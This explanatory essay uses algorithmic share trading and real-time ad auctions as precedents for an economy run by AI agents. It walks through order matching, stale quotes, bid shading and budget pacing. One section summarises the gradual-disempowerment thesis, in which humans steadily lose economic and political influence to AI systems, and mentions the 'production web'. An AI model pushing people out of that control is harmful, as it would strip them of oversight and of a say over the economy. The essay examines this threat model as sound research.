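# Algorithmic trading and real-time ad bidding as precedents for an economy run by AI agents

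## The argument and the terms it needs

Algorithmic trading is trading in which software chooses the timing, price or size of orders. Programmatic advertising is the buying and selling of advertising space by software. Both have been ordinary business for years, and in both, software makes purchases and sales all day that no person has looked at. AI systems can now hold a brokerage account or run an advertising budget on someone's behalf, and some researchers fear that people will lose their influence over an economy in which software makes the decisions. Traders and advertisers handed many decisions to software long before such systems existed, so the history of both industries may be a guide to what comes next.

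### One trade and one ad

Suppose the manager of a pension fund decides to sell 200,000 shares in a supermarket chain. Offering them all at once would push the price down, so the manager gives the order to a broker's execution program. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014) describe how such programs split an institution's large order into many small ones and send these to the market over time. At 10:42 the program decides to sell 300 shares. The order then follows much the same route as an ordinary investor's, which SEC staff traced in a later report on the US stock market. The broker sends it to a trading center, which may be an exchange, an alternative trading system or a dealer off the exchange, and the trading center executes it. The buyer is a market maker, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell and earns the difference between the two prices.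 The market maker's program posted the offer to buy a moment earlier. The fund manager learns of the sale, if at all, from a summary at the end of the day.

Suppose someone opens a recipe page on a phone, and the page has space for an ad. While it loads, the site's software gathers information about the device, the visitor and the visit, and sends it in a message called a bid request to programs that buy ad space for advertisers. The highest bidder, say a car maker, wins and its ad appears, though none of its employees knew this visitor existed. One showing of one ad to one person is called an impression. According to the *Update report into adtech and real time bidding* (2019) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, the whole sequence takes milliseconds, and a single visit can expose a person's data to hundreds of organisations.

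### What counts as an automated transaction

Algorithmic trades and real-time ad purchases are both automated transactions, meaning that software decides on and completes the purchase or sale without a person approving it. Regulators and industry bodies use similar terms with different meanings, so any figure for how much of a market is "algorithmic" depends on the definition used.

The handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority defines *algorithmic trading* as trading in which a computer algorithm sets individual parameters of an order, such as whether to place it, when, at what price and in what quantity, with limited or no human intervention. The definition excludes software that only passes orders on to a trading venue, but includes software that also slices an order or redirects the unfilled part elsewhere, as the European Securities and Markets Authority confirmed (ESMA, 2022).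 The legal term fits the pension fund's sale well, but it is wider than "automated transaction". ESMA's supervisory briefing of 2026, in the copy at RegAlert, treats trading as algorithmic even where a human also intervenes, provided that an algorithm determines some parameter of the order beyond its routing. A trader who clicks "confirm" on a price that a program worked out may therefore be doing algorithmic trading in law, although that trade is not an automated transaction in the sense used here.

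High-frequency trading is algorithmic trading by firms that profit from speed and hold positions for very short times. The FCA's legal definition of a *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* has three parts. The firm uses infrastructure that cuts delay, for instance by placing its computers beside the exchange's. It sends large numbers of orders, quotes or cancellations within the day. And its system starts, generates, routes or executes orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders". The quoted phrase almost exactly describes an automated transaction, but high-frequency trading is only one source of such transactions. Programs that split institutional orders into smaller ones also trade without anyone approving each small order, and SEC staff do not class them as high-frequency trading.

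Advertising terms are nested in a similar way. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body whose definitions the ICO adopts, distinguishes four types of programmatic deal, some at fixed prices and some open only to invited bidders. Real-time bidding is the open auction, held for each impression while the page or app loads. It is the clearest case of a market in which no person takes part in individual transactions, and this comparison relies mostly on it.

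### Three levels of decision

A system that operates with "no human intervention" still depends on human choices. The UK rule that spells out the phrase, in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, applies it to systems that make decisions "according to pre-determined parameters", and somebody has to determine those parameters. It therefore helps to separate three levels of choice, which the pension fund and the car maker can illustrate.

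| Level | In share trading | In ad bidding |
|---|---|---|
| **Execution:** whether to make this trade or bid | Sell 300 shares now, at this price | Bid for this impression, on this phone |
| **Strategy:** what method to follow | Spread the sale across the day in proportion to how much others are trading | Bid more for people who have visited the car maker's website, and stop after five showings to the same person |
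| **Objective:** what the activity is for and how much may be spent | Reduce the fund's stake in supermarkets by 200,000 shares | Sell more of the new model, on a budget of £2 million for the spring |

In both examples people chose the objective and software made the execution decisions. Strategy is harder to assign. A person may write the rule about five showings, or may let a program work out from past results how many showings are worth paying for, in which case the software also decides part of the strategy. Removing people from one level does not necessarily remove them from the others, and much of the disagreement about what these markets prove arises because people are thinking of different levels.

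European supervisors draw nearly the same distinction. ESMA (2026) published its briefing on algorithmic trading on 26 February to align national regulators' practice. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the briefing defines an algorithm as a set of instructions that autonomously determines one or more parameters of an order, and a strategy as the decision logic, built from one or more algorithms, that pursues a defined trading objective. These definitions fit the table's scheme well for execution and strategy, but less well for objectives, because ESMA's examples of an objective include market making and arbitrage (profiting from price differences between markets), which are methods in the table's scheme. A market-making firm's objective is the profit its owners want and the capital they are prepared to risk for it. Under the briefing,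 each strategy must be testable, distinguishable and open to supervisory scrutiny, which suggests that supervisors, too, look for human control above the level of the single trade.

### Language-model agents

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text, including answers, plans and computer code. A language-model agent is a system in which such a model pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a brokerage account or an ad-buying platform. A person or another program gives the model a goal, usually in ordinary language, and a description of the tools it may use. The model writes out an action, such as a search for a company's latest accounts or an instruction to raise a bid. Surrounding software carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next one. This repeats until the model determines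 that the goal has been reached or something stops it. The person who sets the goal need not specify the steps. An agent told to "find customers for this car, and spend no more than £2 million" has an objective and a limit, but may have to work out both the strategy and each execution decision. Some agents request permission before they spend money. If an agent does not, its purchases are automated transactions, like the winning bid for the recipe page.

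### The thesis of gradual disempowerment

Most discussion of catastrophic risk from AI concerns deliberate misuse or an AI system that abruptly seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) describes a slower route to a similar end. Its hypothesis is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation, without any sudden takeover.

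Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why systems such as the economy and the state serve people, as they think these systems do on the whole. One reason is that people act deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, in their view, is that the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A consumer can reliably buy a cup of coffee, for example, because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do work that somebody else wants. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. States also depend on people for taxes, and on soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

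If AI can do the work better or more cheaply, the dependence weakens, and so do the means people deliberately use to exert influence. A strike, for example, achieves little against an employer who does not need the strikers. This can happen without anyone intending it, because firms that keep close human oversight fall behind firms that hand decisions to AI. Losses of influence in one system then spread to others, for instance when companies use their economic power to shape policy. In the milder version, people remain comfortable or even grow richer but lose their say over where the economy is heading. In the severe version, they can no longer secure necessities such as food and energy. The authors think the loss could become irreversible, and count it as a possible existential catastrophe.

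They offer rentier states as a partial precedent, because governments there live on oil or similar revenue and so depend less on their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI tokens (the small units of text that language models process), bases part of its case on the same thesis, that governments drawing most of their revenue from AI capital would lose their incentive to look after citizens.

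Kulveit and colleagues say little about existing automated markets. They write that "some small amount of choices" have already gone to algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics, while decisions by individual people still guide most economic activity. They do not discuss ad auctions. They mention trading again when describing the severe outcome, where financial markets "might move too quickly for human participants to engage with them". That passage concerns a future in which people cannot take a meaningful part in economic decisions "at any level". Human traders' inability to react within a millisecond does not amount to that, although the legal definition of high-frequency trading may give the impression that markets are already too fast for people to take part.

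The paper also offers a reason to use older markets as evidence and a reason for caution. Kulveit and colleagues would like to see measurements of unsupervised spending by AI and historical study of similar dynamics in earlier technological change, and share trading and real-time bidding look like natural places to begin. But Kulveit and colleagues also hold that AI differs in kind from earlier automation, which took over narrow tasks and left people to decide what the results were for. A person using a calculator, for example, still has to know which sum is worth doing. They think AI could take over both the tasks and the decisions about what the results are for.

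### The precedent argument

No author seems to have published a complete argument that these two markets are the precedent for an economy of AI agents. Assembled from its parts, the argument runs as follows.

1. Share trading and online advertising both run without a person approving each transaction.
2. They do so at great scale, and have done so for years.
3. Language-model agents extend this practice and do not begin it.
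4. Accounts of gradual disempowerment predict that human influence falls when people leave processes of this kind.
5. Therefore these two markets are the best available evidence for or against those accounts.

Premise 1 concerns only execution decisions, and it rests on descriptions like those of the FCA and the ICO. Much of what people say about scale also comes from regulators. SEC staff called the use of algorithms in trading "pervasive", in an extract in Regulatory Compliance Watch's *SEC Report on Algorithmic Trading*. An SEC statement, in Deloitte's copy of *Optimizing Our Equity Market Structure*, describes a change over twenty years from mainly manual markets to ones in which "computer algorithms dominate trading". In 2019 the ICO wrote of billions of ads a day in the UK alone.

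No comparable authority supports the claim that agents merely extend the practice. The claim is plausible if the important feature is that nobody approves the purchase, since that was already true of the 300 shares, but it is much less obvious if agents also take over from people in choosing the method or begin to shape what the spending is for.

Premise 4 is a loose paraphrase of Kulveit and colleagues. They write about human labour and thought disappearing from whole societal systems. A market in which people no longer approve individual trades may or may not be a small instance of that. The "production web" described by AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell is a closer match. In it, automated companies come to deal mainly with one another because such deals close faster.

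The fears gain support if people lost their influence over these markets once software took over the transactions, and lose some if owners, regulators and customers kept it. Calling the markets the "best available" evidence also means comparing them with rival evidence from the rentier states. Those states already show what can happen when an institution stops needing the people it governs, but they don't have software making the decisions, as the two markets have had for years.

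## How shares are traded without a person approving each trade

The pension fund's sale of 300 supermarket shares takes place inside an exchange's computer. The exchange keeps an order book, an electronic file of all the bids to buy a share and offers to sell it that have not yet led to a trade. Software called the matching engine maintains this book and carries out the trades. It handles orders from people and programs in the same way.

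### How an order becomes a trade

Most orders carry a limit, which is the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest the seller will accept (hence the full name, limit order book). Just before 10:42, the book for the supermarket's shares might look like this:

| Order | Price | Shares | Time of arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to sell | $50.02 | 700 | 10:41:40 |
| Offer to sell, from the market maker | $50.01 | 1,000 | 10:41:55 |
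| Bid to buy, from the market maker | $50.00 | 500 | 10:41:51 |
| Bid to buy | $50.00 | 400 | 10:41:58 |
| Bid to buy | $49.99 | 900 | 10:41:30 |

The fund's program now sends an order to sell 300 shares at $50.00 or better, and the matching engine works through it in steps.

1. The engine gives the order a sequence number and a time stamp.
2. It checks whether any bid in the book meets the seller's limit. Two do.
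3. It starts with the best price and, where several orders share that price, with the one that arrived first. The market maker's bid came in seven seconds before the other bid at $50.00, so the market maker buys all 300 shares and still has a bid for 200 in the book.
4. If the order had been too large for the bids at $50.00, the engine would have added the remainder to the book as an offer at that price.

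Anyone with an order in the book can send a cancellation, and the engine then deletes whatever part of the order has not yet traded. Cancellations arrive in the same stream as new orders, so one that arrives just after a matching order is too late to stop that trade.

Matching buy and sell orders requires no judgement. *Insurgent capitalism* (MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra, 2014) describes the code of one influential matching engine from the 1990s. Its programmer said the central routine starts at the top of the order book and matches orders until either the shares or the opposing orders run out.

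Traders say an order "takes" if it can trade immediately against an order already in the book, as the fund's did, and "makes" if it has to wait there. Taking is faster but normally costs at least a cent more per share. A buyer who takes pays $50.01, while one who makes can bid $50.00 but may not get the shares. Most US exchanges add to the difference by charging takers a fee and paying makers a small rebate.

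The exchange announces every new order, cancellation and trade in a separate message, and trading firms' computers use these messages to keep their own up-to-date copy of the book. A million messages a second is routine in the US share market, according to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who interviewed 194 market participants for *Material Signals* (2018). He cites a peak of 10.6 million a second in a single New Jersey data centre on 7 December 2016. One trader told MacKenzie that a firm has to slow the data down before showing it to a person, who would otherwise see only a blur (*A Sociology of Algorithms*, 2014).

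### Three kinds of program

Execution algorithms, like the one selling the pension fund's 200,000 shares, split a large block into small orders partly to hide it from other traders. The programs vary the size and timing of the orders to make the pattern harder to see, but they can't vary them much because the whole block has to be sold by a deadline. One high-frequency trader told MacKenzie that the programs were still extremely predictable. Critics accuse high-frequency firms of detecting these blocks and trading ahead of them. Some traders MacKenzie spoke to denied that their own firms did this but agreed that it could be done.

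Market-making programs revise their bids and offers as conditions change. If the market maker in the table buys 100 shares at $50.00 and sells them at $50.01, it earns one dollar before fees and rebates. Margins that small require enormous volume, and MacKenzie's *The War Among Algorithms* reports that the largest market-making firms trade hundreds of millions or even billions of shares a day. Human market makers did the same job for a long time but charged more for it.

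Traders call the remaining kind "taking" programs. These spend most of their time waiting, and trade when they calculate that a bid or offer is out of date, or that the same share is cheaper on one exchange than on another. Simple price gaps between exchanges have become rare, and more often the programs use a price change in one place to predict a change in another. The best-known example is futures on share indexes, which are contracts whose value follows the market as a whole. These futures trade in Chicago, and a sharp move in their price nearly always comes a tiny fraction of a second before the same move in share prices in New Jersey.

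MacKenzie found four widely used classes of information that trigger these programs: moves in index futures, changes in the balance of bids and offers for the share, changes in the order books of other exchanges, and moves in related shares or other assets. One trader said that these made up about 99% of everything in high-frequency share trading. People in a secretive business chose what to tell MacKenzie, and he had no list of firms from which to draw a random sample. But he checked their accounts against those of the companies that sell them communication links, and against economists' studies of trading data, so the broad picture is probably right even if the details of the firms' methods remain hidden.

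### A quote that is five cents out of date

Suppose the market maker is still offering 1,000 shares at $50.01 when index futures jump in Chicago. Everyone who sees the jump can work out that the supermarket's shares are now worth about $50.06. Traders call the $50.01 offer a stale quote. The market maker's program sends a cancellation, and a taking program at another firm sends an order to buy. If the cancellation reaches the matching engine first, the offer is withdrawn. If the order arrives first, the other firm buys the shares for about five cents less than they are worth.

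If the buy order arrives before the cancellation, the other firm pays $50,010 for shares worth $50,060 and gains $50. The market maker has to replace the shares at the new price, so it loses $50. It normally earns a cent a share, or $10 for buying and reselling 1,000 shares, so one late cancellation wipes out the income from five such rounds.

A high-frequency trader told MacKenzie that by October 2016 a program had to respond to the simpler kinds of signal in under a microsecond (a millionth of a second). In December 2011, five microseconds had been fast enough. A person takes about a fifth of a second, or 200,000 microseconds, to react to a change on a screen, even without considering whether the trade is wise.

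If a market maker required an employee to approve every price change, its offers would stay in the book for a second or more after each piece of news, and faster firms would buy the shares that were now priced too low. It might protect itself by asking $50.07 from the start, but buyers would then go to cheaper rivals first, leaving it with hardly any trades. The firms that buy from market makers are under the same pressure to automate, because only one of them can buy the 1,000 shares. Once some firms have automated, the others have to do the same or find a different business.

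Trading firms have paid large sums for small gains in speed, which suggests that they think speed matters. In 2010, Spread Networks opened a fibre-optic cable that ran closer to a straight line between Chicago and New Jersey than any other. Its fastest fibres cost $176,000 a month, and one of MacKenzie's interviewees said that customers had to sign for five years, which comes to more than $10 million. Within about a year, microwave links were faster than the cable, because radio waves travel faster in air than light does in glass. MacKenzie estimates that the links saved roughly two milliseconds.

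Bad weather supplied some evidence that stale quotes matter in real markets. Rain and snow interrupt microwave signals, and in 2011 and 2012 only some firms had the fastest microwave links, which they used to trade against quotes others had posted. A study that MacKenzie cites found that other investors could trade on better terms when the weather cut these links, as one would expect if market makers had less to fear from faster firms. By the end of 2012 most firms could rent an equally fast connection, and the effect disappeared.

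The pension fund is under much less pressure to trade quickly. A trader could click to approve each sale of 300 shares, as traders once did, and the main drawbacks would be extra wages and delay. Human approval is impossible for firms that post quotes, or trade against outdated ones, in a market that processes messages one at a time in order of arrival. The economist Eric Budish has proposed replacing that rule with frequent auctions, in which being a microsecond faster would seldom matter.

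### From trading floors to data centres

MacKenzie divides the history into three arrangements. At first, people traded with people. Then people traded through a matching engine, using a screen and a keyboard. Finally, programs also placed most of the orders. US share trading went through all three in little more than a decade.

Until the mid-1990s, nearly every US share trade needed a person, usually on a trading floor or on the telephone. On the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a trader called a specialist kept the order book for each share and let few others see it. Nasdaq, the other big market, had no floor, so its dealers posted prices on screens and traded by phone. For many shares, they tacitly kept a gap of at least 25 cents between their buying and selling prices.

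People were exploiting out-of-date price quotes before programs did. During the crash of 1987, some Nasdaq dealers stopped responding to small electronic orders, so the SEC made dealers' posted prices binding for such orders. Freelance traders in lower Manhattan soon noticed that dealers were often slow to update those prices. They watched the screens and bought or sold before the dealers caught up. By the mid-1990s about 2,000 people were doing this, and the dealers called them bandits.

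The bandits found it harder to get out of their positions than into them, so Josh Levine, a programmer, and Jeffrey Citron, a trader, launched Island in February 1996 to let them trade with one another without going through a dealer. MacKenzie and Pardo-Guerra report that Island's engine answered an order in about two milliseconds, while Instinet, an older electronic system, could take two seconds. Island showed its whole order book to everyone and let prices move in steps of 1/256 of a dollar, when the usual step was an eighth. It charged traders a quarter of a cent a share for accepting an order already on the book and paid a tenth of a cent a share to the traders who had posted those orders.

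These features also suited automated market making, which had been nearly impossible on the NYSE. The first firm to sign up was Automated Trading Desk, founded in 1988 and the subject of MacKenzie's *A Material Political Economy* (2016). Another early customer, Tradebot, found that signals from its Kansas City office took about ten milliseconds to reach New York, so around 2002 it paid to put its computers in Island's building. Exchanges now routinely sell this service, called co-location. Automated firms kept good prices in Island's order book, which attracted more traders, and rival venues copied the arrangement. Chi-X, which opened in Europe in 2007, ran on an engine written by a former Island programmer.

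Regulators then removed two of the older markets' protections. The first was the large minimum step between prices. Exchanges went from eighths of a dollar to sixteenths in 1997, after the dealer Bernard Madoff made the change first. The SEC then pushed for one-cent steps, and the change was complete by April 2001, according to the SEC Historical Society, a non-profit separate from the regulator. A market maker that had earned 25 cents a share might now earn one cent, which made it hard to pay a room full of traders.

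Rules from the 1970s also protected the NYSE by giving its floor time to respond. If another exchange's floor was showing a better price, a trader was supposed to send the order there and wait up to two minutes (later 30 seconds) for a specialist to answer. In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS, which ended the duty to wait for a price that only a person could confirm. Over the next five years the NYSE's share of trading in the companies listed on it fell from 80% to just over 20%. McNamara (2016) writes in *The Law and Ethics of High-Frequency Trading* that the rule took effect in 2007 and soon left the trading floor as little more than a backdrop for television reports.

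Nobody seems to have planned this outcome. MacKenzie found no evidence that the SEC wanted to promote high-frequency trading, and Levine had built Island mainly for people trading at keyboards. Nasdaq and the NYSE adopted similar technology because they were losing business. Competition drove the change, much as Kulveit and colleagues expect it to drive the spread of AI, but official decisions mattered at nearly every step. Traflet and Gruver (2015) argue that high-frequency trading could not exist on its present scale under certain older rules. Other markets developed differently. MacKenzie estimated that high-frequency trading made up only about a tenth of immediate-delivery currency trading, and dealers in US government bonds still kept high-frequency firms almost entirely out of the part of the market where dealers serve their own customers.

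### What people decide and what programs learn

People in a trading firm write the programs, choose the information they use and decide how much money they may put at risk. One of MacKenzie's interviewees had only the week before written the code that combines several exchanges' order books. Another described giving extra weight to orders from whichever exchange was fastest. These are strategy decisions, in the earlier table's terms. People revise them often, but they take no part in the thousands of trades that follow.

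People also supervise the programs, though their view of what the programs do is limited. A trader told MacKenzie that someone could honestly describe what a firm's programs were doing and still be wrong, because the firm was measuring it badly. ESMA's briefing requires firms to answer to supervisors for each strategy, and the law can also hold the people behind an order responsible. Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to create a false impression of demand and profit from how other programs respond. Traders tolerated it informally for years, but prosecutors now bring criminal charges that can lead to prison.

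How much of the strategy comes from people depends partly on how the program makes its predictions. Most of the firms MacKenzie studied used what was in effect a linear regression, which adds up several signals after multiplying each by a weight:

predicted price = current price + *a* × (move in index futures) + *b* × (surplus of bids over offers) + *c* × (moves in the same share on other exchanges)

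If the current price is $50.01 and the three terms are three cents, one cent and one cent, the prediction is $50.06. A taking program buys if the prediction exceeds the price on offer by more than the cost of trading. A person chose the three signals and the condition for buying, but even in this simple method, the weights are usually set by fitting the formula to past data rather than by hand.

With machine learning, more of a trading program comes from data. MacKenzie describes firms that search huge records of past orders for recurring reactions to the same event. A recurring reaction probably comes from a single rival's program, and a firm that spots the reaction can predict what that program will do next, even though the order book is anonymous. People choose the data and the aim of the search, and the software finds the pattern.

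Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, usually in a simulation, with a numerical reward for good results. An execution program for a pension fund selling shares could take in the number of shares left to sell, the time left and the current order book. It could then sell more, sell less or wait, and its reward would depend on how its sale prices compared with the price at the start. A conventional program might follow a written rule such as "stay at a tenth of total trading volume", whereas the trained program may learn to hold back when there are few bids in the book, without anyone having written that rule or being able to state it precisely afterwards. The fund still decides how many shares to sell and by when, and somebody still chooses the reward. Firms guard their methods closely, so it is hard to establish how much live trading works this way.

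The speed races probably favour simpler models. MacKenzie notes that the fastest firms run their programs on specialised chips that are much less flexible than ordinary computers. A large model also takes time to produce an answer. An execution program working through an order over several hours can wait longer for an answer.

### How much of the market is automated

Estimates of high-frequency trading's share of US stock trading range from about half to 65%. The London Review of Books' *Scalpers Inc* gives 65% of trading on public stock markets by 2008. *Constructing Envelopes*, by Marti, Lawrence and Steele, gives more than 60% of transactions by 2009, citing a 2017 publication. The SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation* gives about 50% of trades for the same year. The consultancy Tabb Group estimated the share by value in 2010 at 56% in the United States and 38% in Europe.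 In 2018 MacKenzie wrote that most observers put it at around half of all purchases and sales of US shares.

The high-frequency share may have fallen a little after 2009, but the difference between 60% and 50% is no larger than the disagreement about the 2009 figure, so there is no clear trend. At most, these figures show that high-frequency trading grew from a fringe activity in the 1990s to about half of US share trading within some fifteen years, and still made up about half in 2018.

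The disagreement arises partly because public data do not show whether a person or a program placed an order, or whether it came from a high-frequency firm. Researchers have to infer this from trading behaviour or rely on what firms report. They also have to decide whether to count only specialist firms or also similar trading desks inside banks.

Estimates of how much trading high-frequency firms do also depend on what is counted. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, so if every trade were between a high-frequency firm and an ordinary investor, high-frequency firms would take part in 100% of trades but make only 50% of the purchases and sales. In an article, "half of trading" may refer to either measure. Counting trades, shares or dollars also gives different results, because high-frequency trades tend to be small.

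These estimates leave out execution algorithms, which account for a substantial further part of the market, though MacKenzie found no agreed figure for it. Many trades are also automated on one side only. When someone taps "buy" in a phone app and a market maker's program sells, a person has approved only the purchase.

Turnover, the total value of everything traded, is large partly because market makers resell shares quickly. A firm that trades 200 million shares in a day at an average of $50 produces $10 billion of turnover while owning very little at any one time. High-frequency firms' profits are far smaller than their turnover. Tabb Group put them at about $7.2 billion in 2009 and $1.3 billion in 2014, according to McNamara.

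Orders greatly outnumber trades. A market maker that changes its offer thirty times before anyone accepts it has placed thirty orders for one trade, which is not unusual because news arrives constantly. The ratio of orders to trades therefore reflects how often programs revise their prices more than how much anyone buys or sells. High-frequency firms look even more dominant when their share is measured in orders instead of trades, so two percentages are comparable only if they use the same unit.

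## How an advertising space is auctioned while a page loads

Advertising exchanges hold a separate auction for each impression and close it in a fraction of a second. They do not keep an order book because the ad space on the recipe page has value only while one particular visitor is looking at it, whereas an unsold share can still be sold a minute later.

For most of advertising's history, people negotiated these sales. McStay (2017), in *Micro-Moments, Liquidity, Intimacy and Automation*, describes how deals took days or weeks and advertisers had to book space far ahead. Ad networks later bundled space from many websites and sold it in bulk. The first ad exchanges, which appeared around 2005 according to *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016), allowed each impression to be priced separately. This matters because the same space may be worth a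 lot to the car maker if the visitor spent last night comparing cars, but almost nothing if the visitor is a twelve-year-old.

A supply-side platform offers space on the exchange on behalf of publishers, meaning the owners of sites and apps. A demand-side platform, or buying platform, bids on behalf of advertisers. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) compares the exchange to an auction house. One company may do several of these jobs, as Google does.

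### From the page to the ad

When the visitor opens the recipe page, the sale goes through these steps, based on *Establishing Trust in Online Advertising with Signed Transactions* (2020).

1. The page calls the publisher's ad server. The server may add what it knows about the visitor, and it checks whether an advertiser has already bought this kind of space directly. If so, that ad appears and there is no open auction.
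2. Otherwise the server tries any private sales channels the publisher has. If those fail, a supply-side platform passes the space to an exchange, which sends a bid request to many buying platforms at once.
3. Each buying platform looks for campaigns that fit the request. It replies with a price and the web address of an ad, or declines.
4. When the time for bids runs out, the exchange picks the highest one and sends the winner a win notice.
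5. The ad's address travels back to the phone, which downloads the ad and shows it.

A buying platform usually works for many advertisers, so step 3 can include a small auction among them. The car maker may have to beat a shoe shop on the same platform before it can bid against advertisers on other platforms, as *Real-Time Bidding Benchmarking with iPinYou Dataset* (2014) explains.

These companies can deal with one another because they share a message format, OpenRTB. Three buying platforms and three supply-side platforms started the project in November 2010, and the IAB adopted it as an industry standard in January 2012. IAB's *OpenRTB API Specification Version 2.5* (2016) defines the requests, the bids and the notices that follow, but leaves each business free to decide how it operates. The exchange sends the bidder's pricing software a win notice when a bid succeeds and a separate billing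 notice when the money should be counted as spent. It can therefore choose to charge only when the ad reaches the phone. IAB Tech Lab, which now maintains the standard, plans to extend it to AI agents.

For the recipe page, a bid request might contain the following.

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Impression | One banner, 300 by 250 pixels, minimum price $1.50 per thousand |
| Site | The page's address and its subject, cooking |
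| Device | The phone's model, operating system and internet address |
| User | A code that lets buying platforms recognise the visitor |
| Pricing rule | First price |
| Time limit | 100 milliseconds |

The only compulsory parts of a bid request are a reference number and a description of the impression, according to *Real-time bidding*, an explainer from the trade news site PPC Land. In practice, requests contain much more, and every buying platform that receives one gets the visitor's data whether or not it bids.

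The bid has the strictest deadline, which the exchange states in the request. *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* (2016) gives 100 milliseconds as an example. Google's *Latency Restrictions and Peering* gives a typical range of 80 to 1,000 milliseconds, which includes network travel as well as the calculation. For ads on internet-connected televisions, Magnite's *OpenRTB Specification for Bidders* gives 250 milliseconds, a figure from 2015. Late bids don't count, and Google also sends fewer requests to platforms that return less than 85% of their answers on time. Google's *Testing and Releasing Your Application* sets a stricter limit, allowing at most 2% of answers to be late. At Google, the request, bid and auction together take around 100 milliseconds.

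Publishers set their own, longer limit on the bidding. Many use Prebid, free software that requests prices from several exchanges at once. PPC Land reports that the project recommends waiting at most 1,000 milliseconds for bids and setting a backstop of at most 3,000 milliseconds, after which the page calls the ad server even if Prebid has failed to load. The direct-sales check in step 1 and the download in step 5 have no comparable deadline, though a slow page annoys visitors.

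Speed matters less in ad auctions than in share trading because an ad exchange waits and then compares prices. A bid that arrives after 20 milliseconds has no advantage over one that arrives after 90. This is close to the frequent auctions that Budish proposed for shares. Google does advise buying platforms to put their servers near its "trading locations", such as Northern Virginia and Amsterdam, but the benefit is more time to calculate a bid. PubMatic, which runs an exchange, says new AI models and faster chips cut its auction timeouts by 85%.

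### What the impression is worth

The car maker's buying platform has to turn the bid request into a price. Suppose one click in 500 leads to a sale, and a sale brings a profit of $1,000. A click is then worth $2. If the platform estimates that this visitor has a 0.2% chance of clicking, the calculation is

value of the impression = chance of a click × value of a click = 0.002 × $2 = $0.004

The industry quotes prices per thousand impressions, so this impression is worth $4 per thousand. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Empowered Real-Time Bidding for Online Advertisement Auctioning* (2022) describes the general case, in which each platform has its own bidding function and weighs potential revenue against possible cost.

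Paying a person to check the purchase would make no sense, even if the page load could be delayed. An employee on $15 an hour costs about $0.004 a second, so one second of checking would cost as much as the ad is worth.

Suppose two rivals bid $3 and $2 per thousand. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the runner-up's bid, typically plus a cent. The car maker bids $4, wins, and pays $3.01. It has no reason to bid any other amount. Bidding $5 would change the result only if a rival had bid between $4 and $5, and the car maker would then pay more than the impression is worth. If it bid $3.50, it would lose to any rival who bid between $3.50 and $4 and miss a purchase worth making.

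In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid. A bid of $4 would win but gain nothing. The ideal bid is $3.01, but the car maker can't see the other bids, so its platform has to estimate how likely each possible bid is to win and choose the one with the highest expected gain:

expected gain = (value − bid) × chance of winning

With invented but plausible chances of winning, the choice looks like this.

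| Bid per thousand | Chance of winning | Gain if it wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.50 | 40% | $1.50 | $0.60 |
| $3.10 | 70% | $0.90 | $0.63 |
| $3.50 | 80% | $0.50 | $0.40 |
| $4.00 | 90% | $0.00 | $0.00 |

The best of these bids is $3.10. It beats rival bids of $3 and $2, and the car maker pays nine cents per thousand more than it would under the second-price rule. Bidding below full value like this is called bid shading. Buying platforms estimate each bid's chance of winning from the results of earlier auctions.

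Shading a bid risks losing the auction. If the best rival had bid $3.20, the car maker would have lost an impression worth $4 to it. Publishers don't necessarily earn more when winners pay what they bid, because rivals shade their bids too. Under textbook assumptions, the two formats bring in the same revenue on average.

### Why the industry changed the pricing rule

Second-price auctions were the norm for about a decade. According to PPC Land, display advertising (such as banners) switched to first-price auctions in 2018 and 2019.

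One was header bidding, in which a publisher asks several exchanges for prices at the same time, usually with software such as Prebid. Suppose exchange A receives bids of $4 and $1, and exchange B receives bids of $3 and $2.50. Under the second-price rule, A offers the publisher $1.01 and B offers $2.51. The publisher sells through B, although the highest bidder was on A. If both exchanges use the first-price rule, they offer $4 and $3, and the highest bidder wins.

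Buyers also wanted prices they could check. In a first-price auction, the winner can compare the bill with its own bid instead of relying on the exchange to report the runner-up's bid, as it must in a second-price auction.

The change to first-price auctions did not need a new standard, because each OpenRTB request can include a field for the pricing rule. The default in the 2016 specification is second price, and PPC Land still lists it as the default. But the bidding programs had to change, because a program that kept bidding the full value of a space would have gained nothing by winning.

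### Making the budget last

The car maker has £2 million for the spring, or about £22,000 a day. A program that bid full value for every suitable visitor might spend the day's money before lunch and miss everyone who browses in the evening. To prevent this, the software uses budget pacing, which means it regularly compares its spending with a schedule. If it is ahead, it can skip some auctions at random or reduce all its bids.

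Suppose the schedule allows £8,000 by noon and the program has spent £11,000. The program then multiplies every bid by 0.8. In a second-price auction, it bids $3.20 for the impression worth $4, which still beats the rival's $3. It bids $2.80 for another impression worth $3.50 and loses to the rival. Lowering the bids gives up the purchases with the smallest gain first, whereas skipping auctions at random would also give up purchases with large gains.

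A multiplier like 0.8 reflects what the money could buy later. If an extra pound this evening would buy advertising worth £1.25, the program shouldn't spend a pound now on advertising worth less than that. So it should bid at most the advertising's value divided by 1.25, or 0.8 times the value. In a first-price auction, shading reduces the bid further. The program doesn't know in advance what a pound will buy in the evening, so it has to keep correcting its bids. *Feedback Control of Real-Time Display Advertising* applies control theory, the branch of engineering that also covers thermostats, to these corrections.

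### How much of this follows written rules

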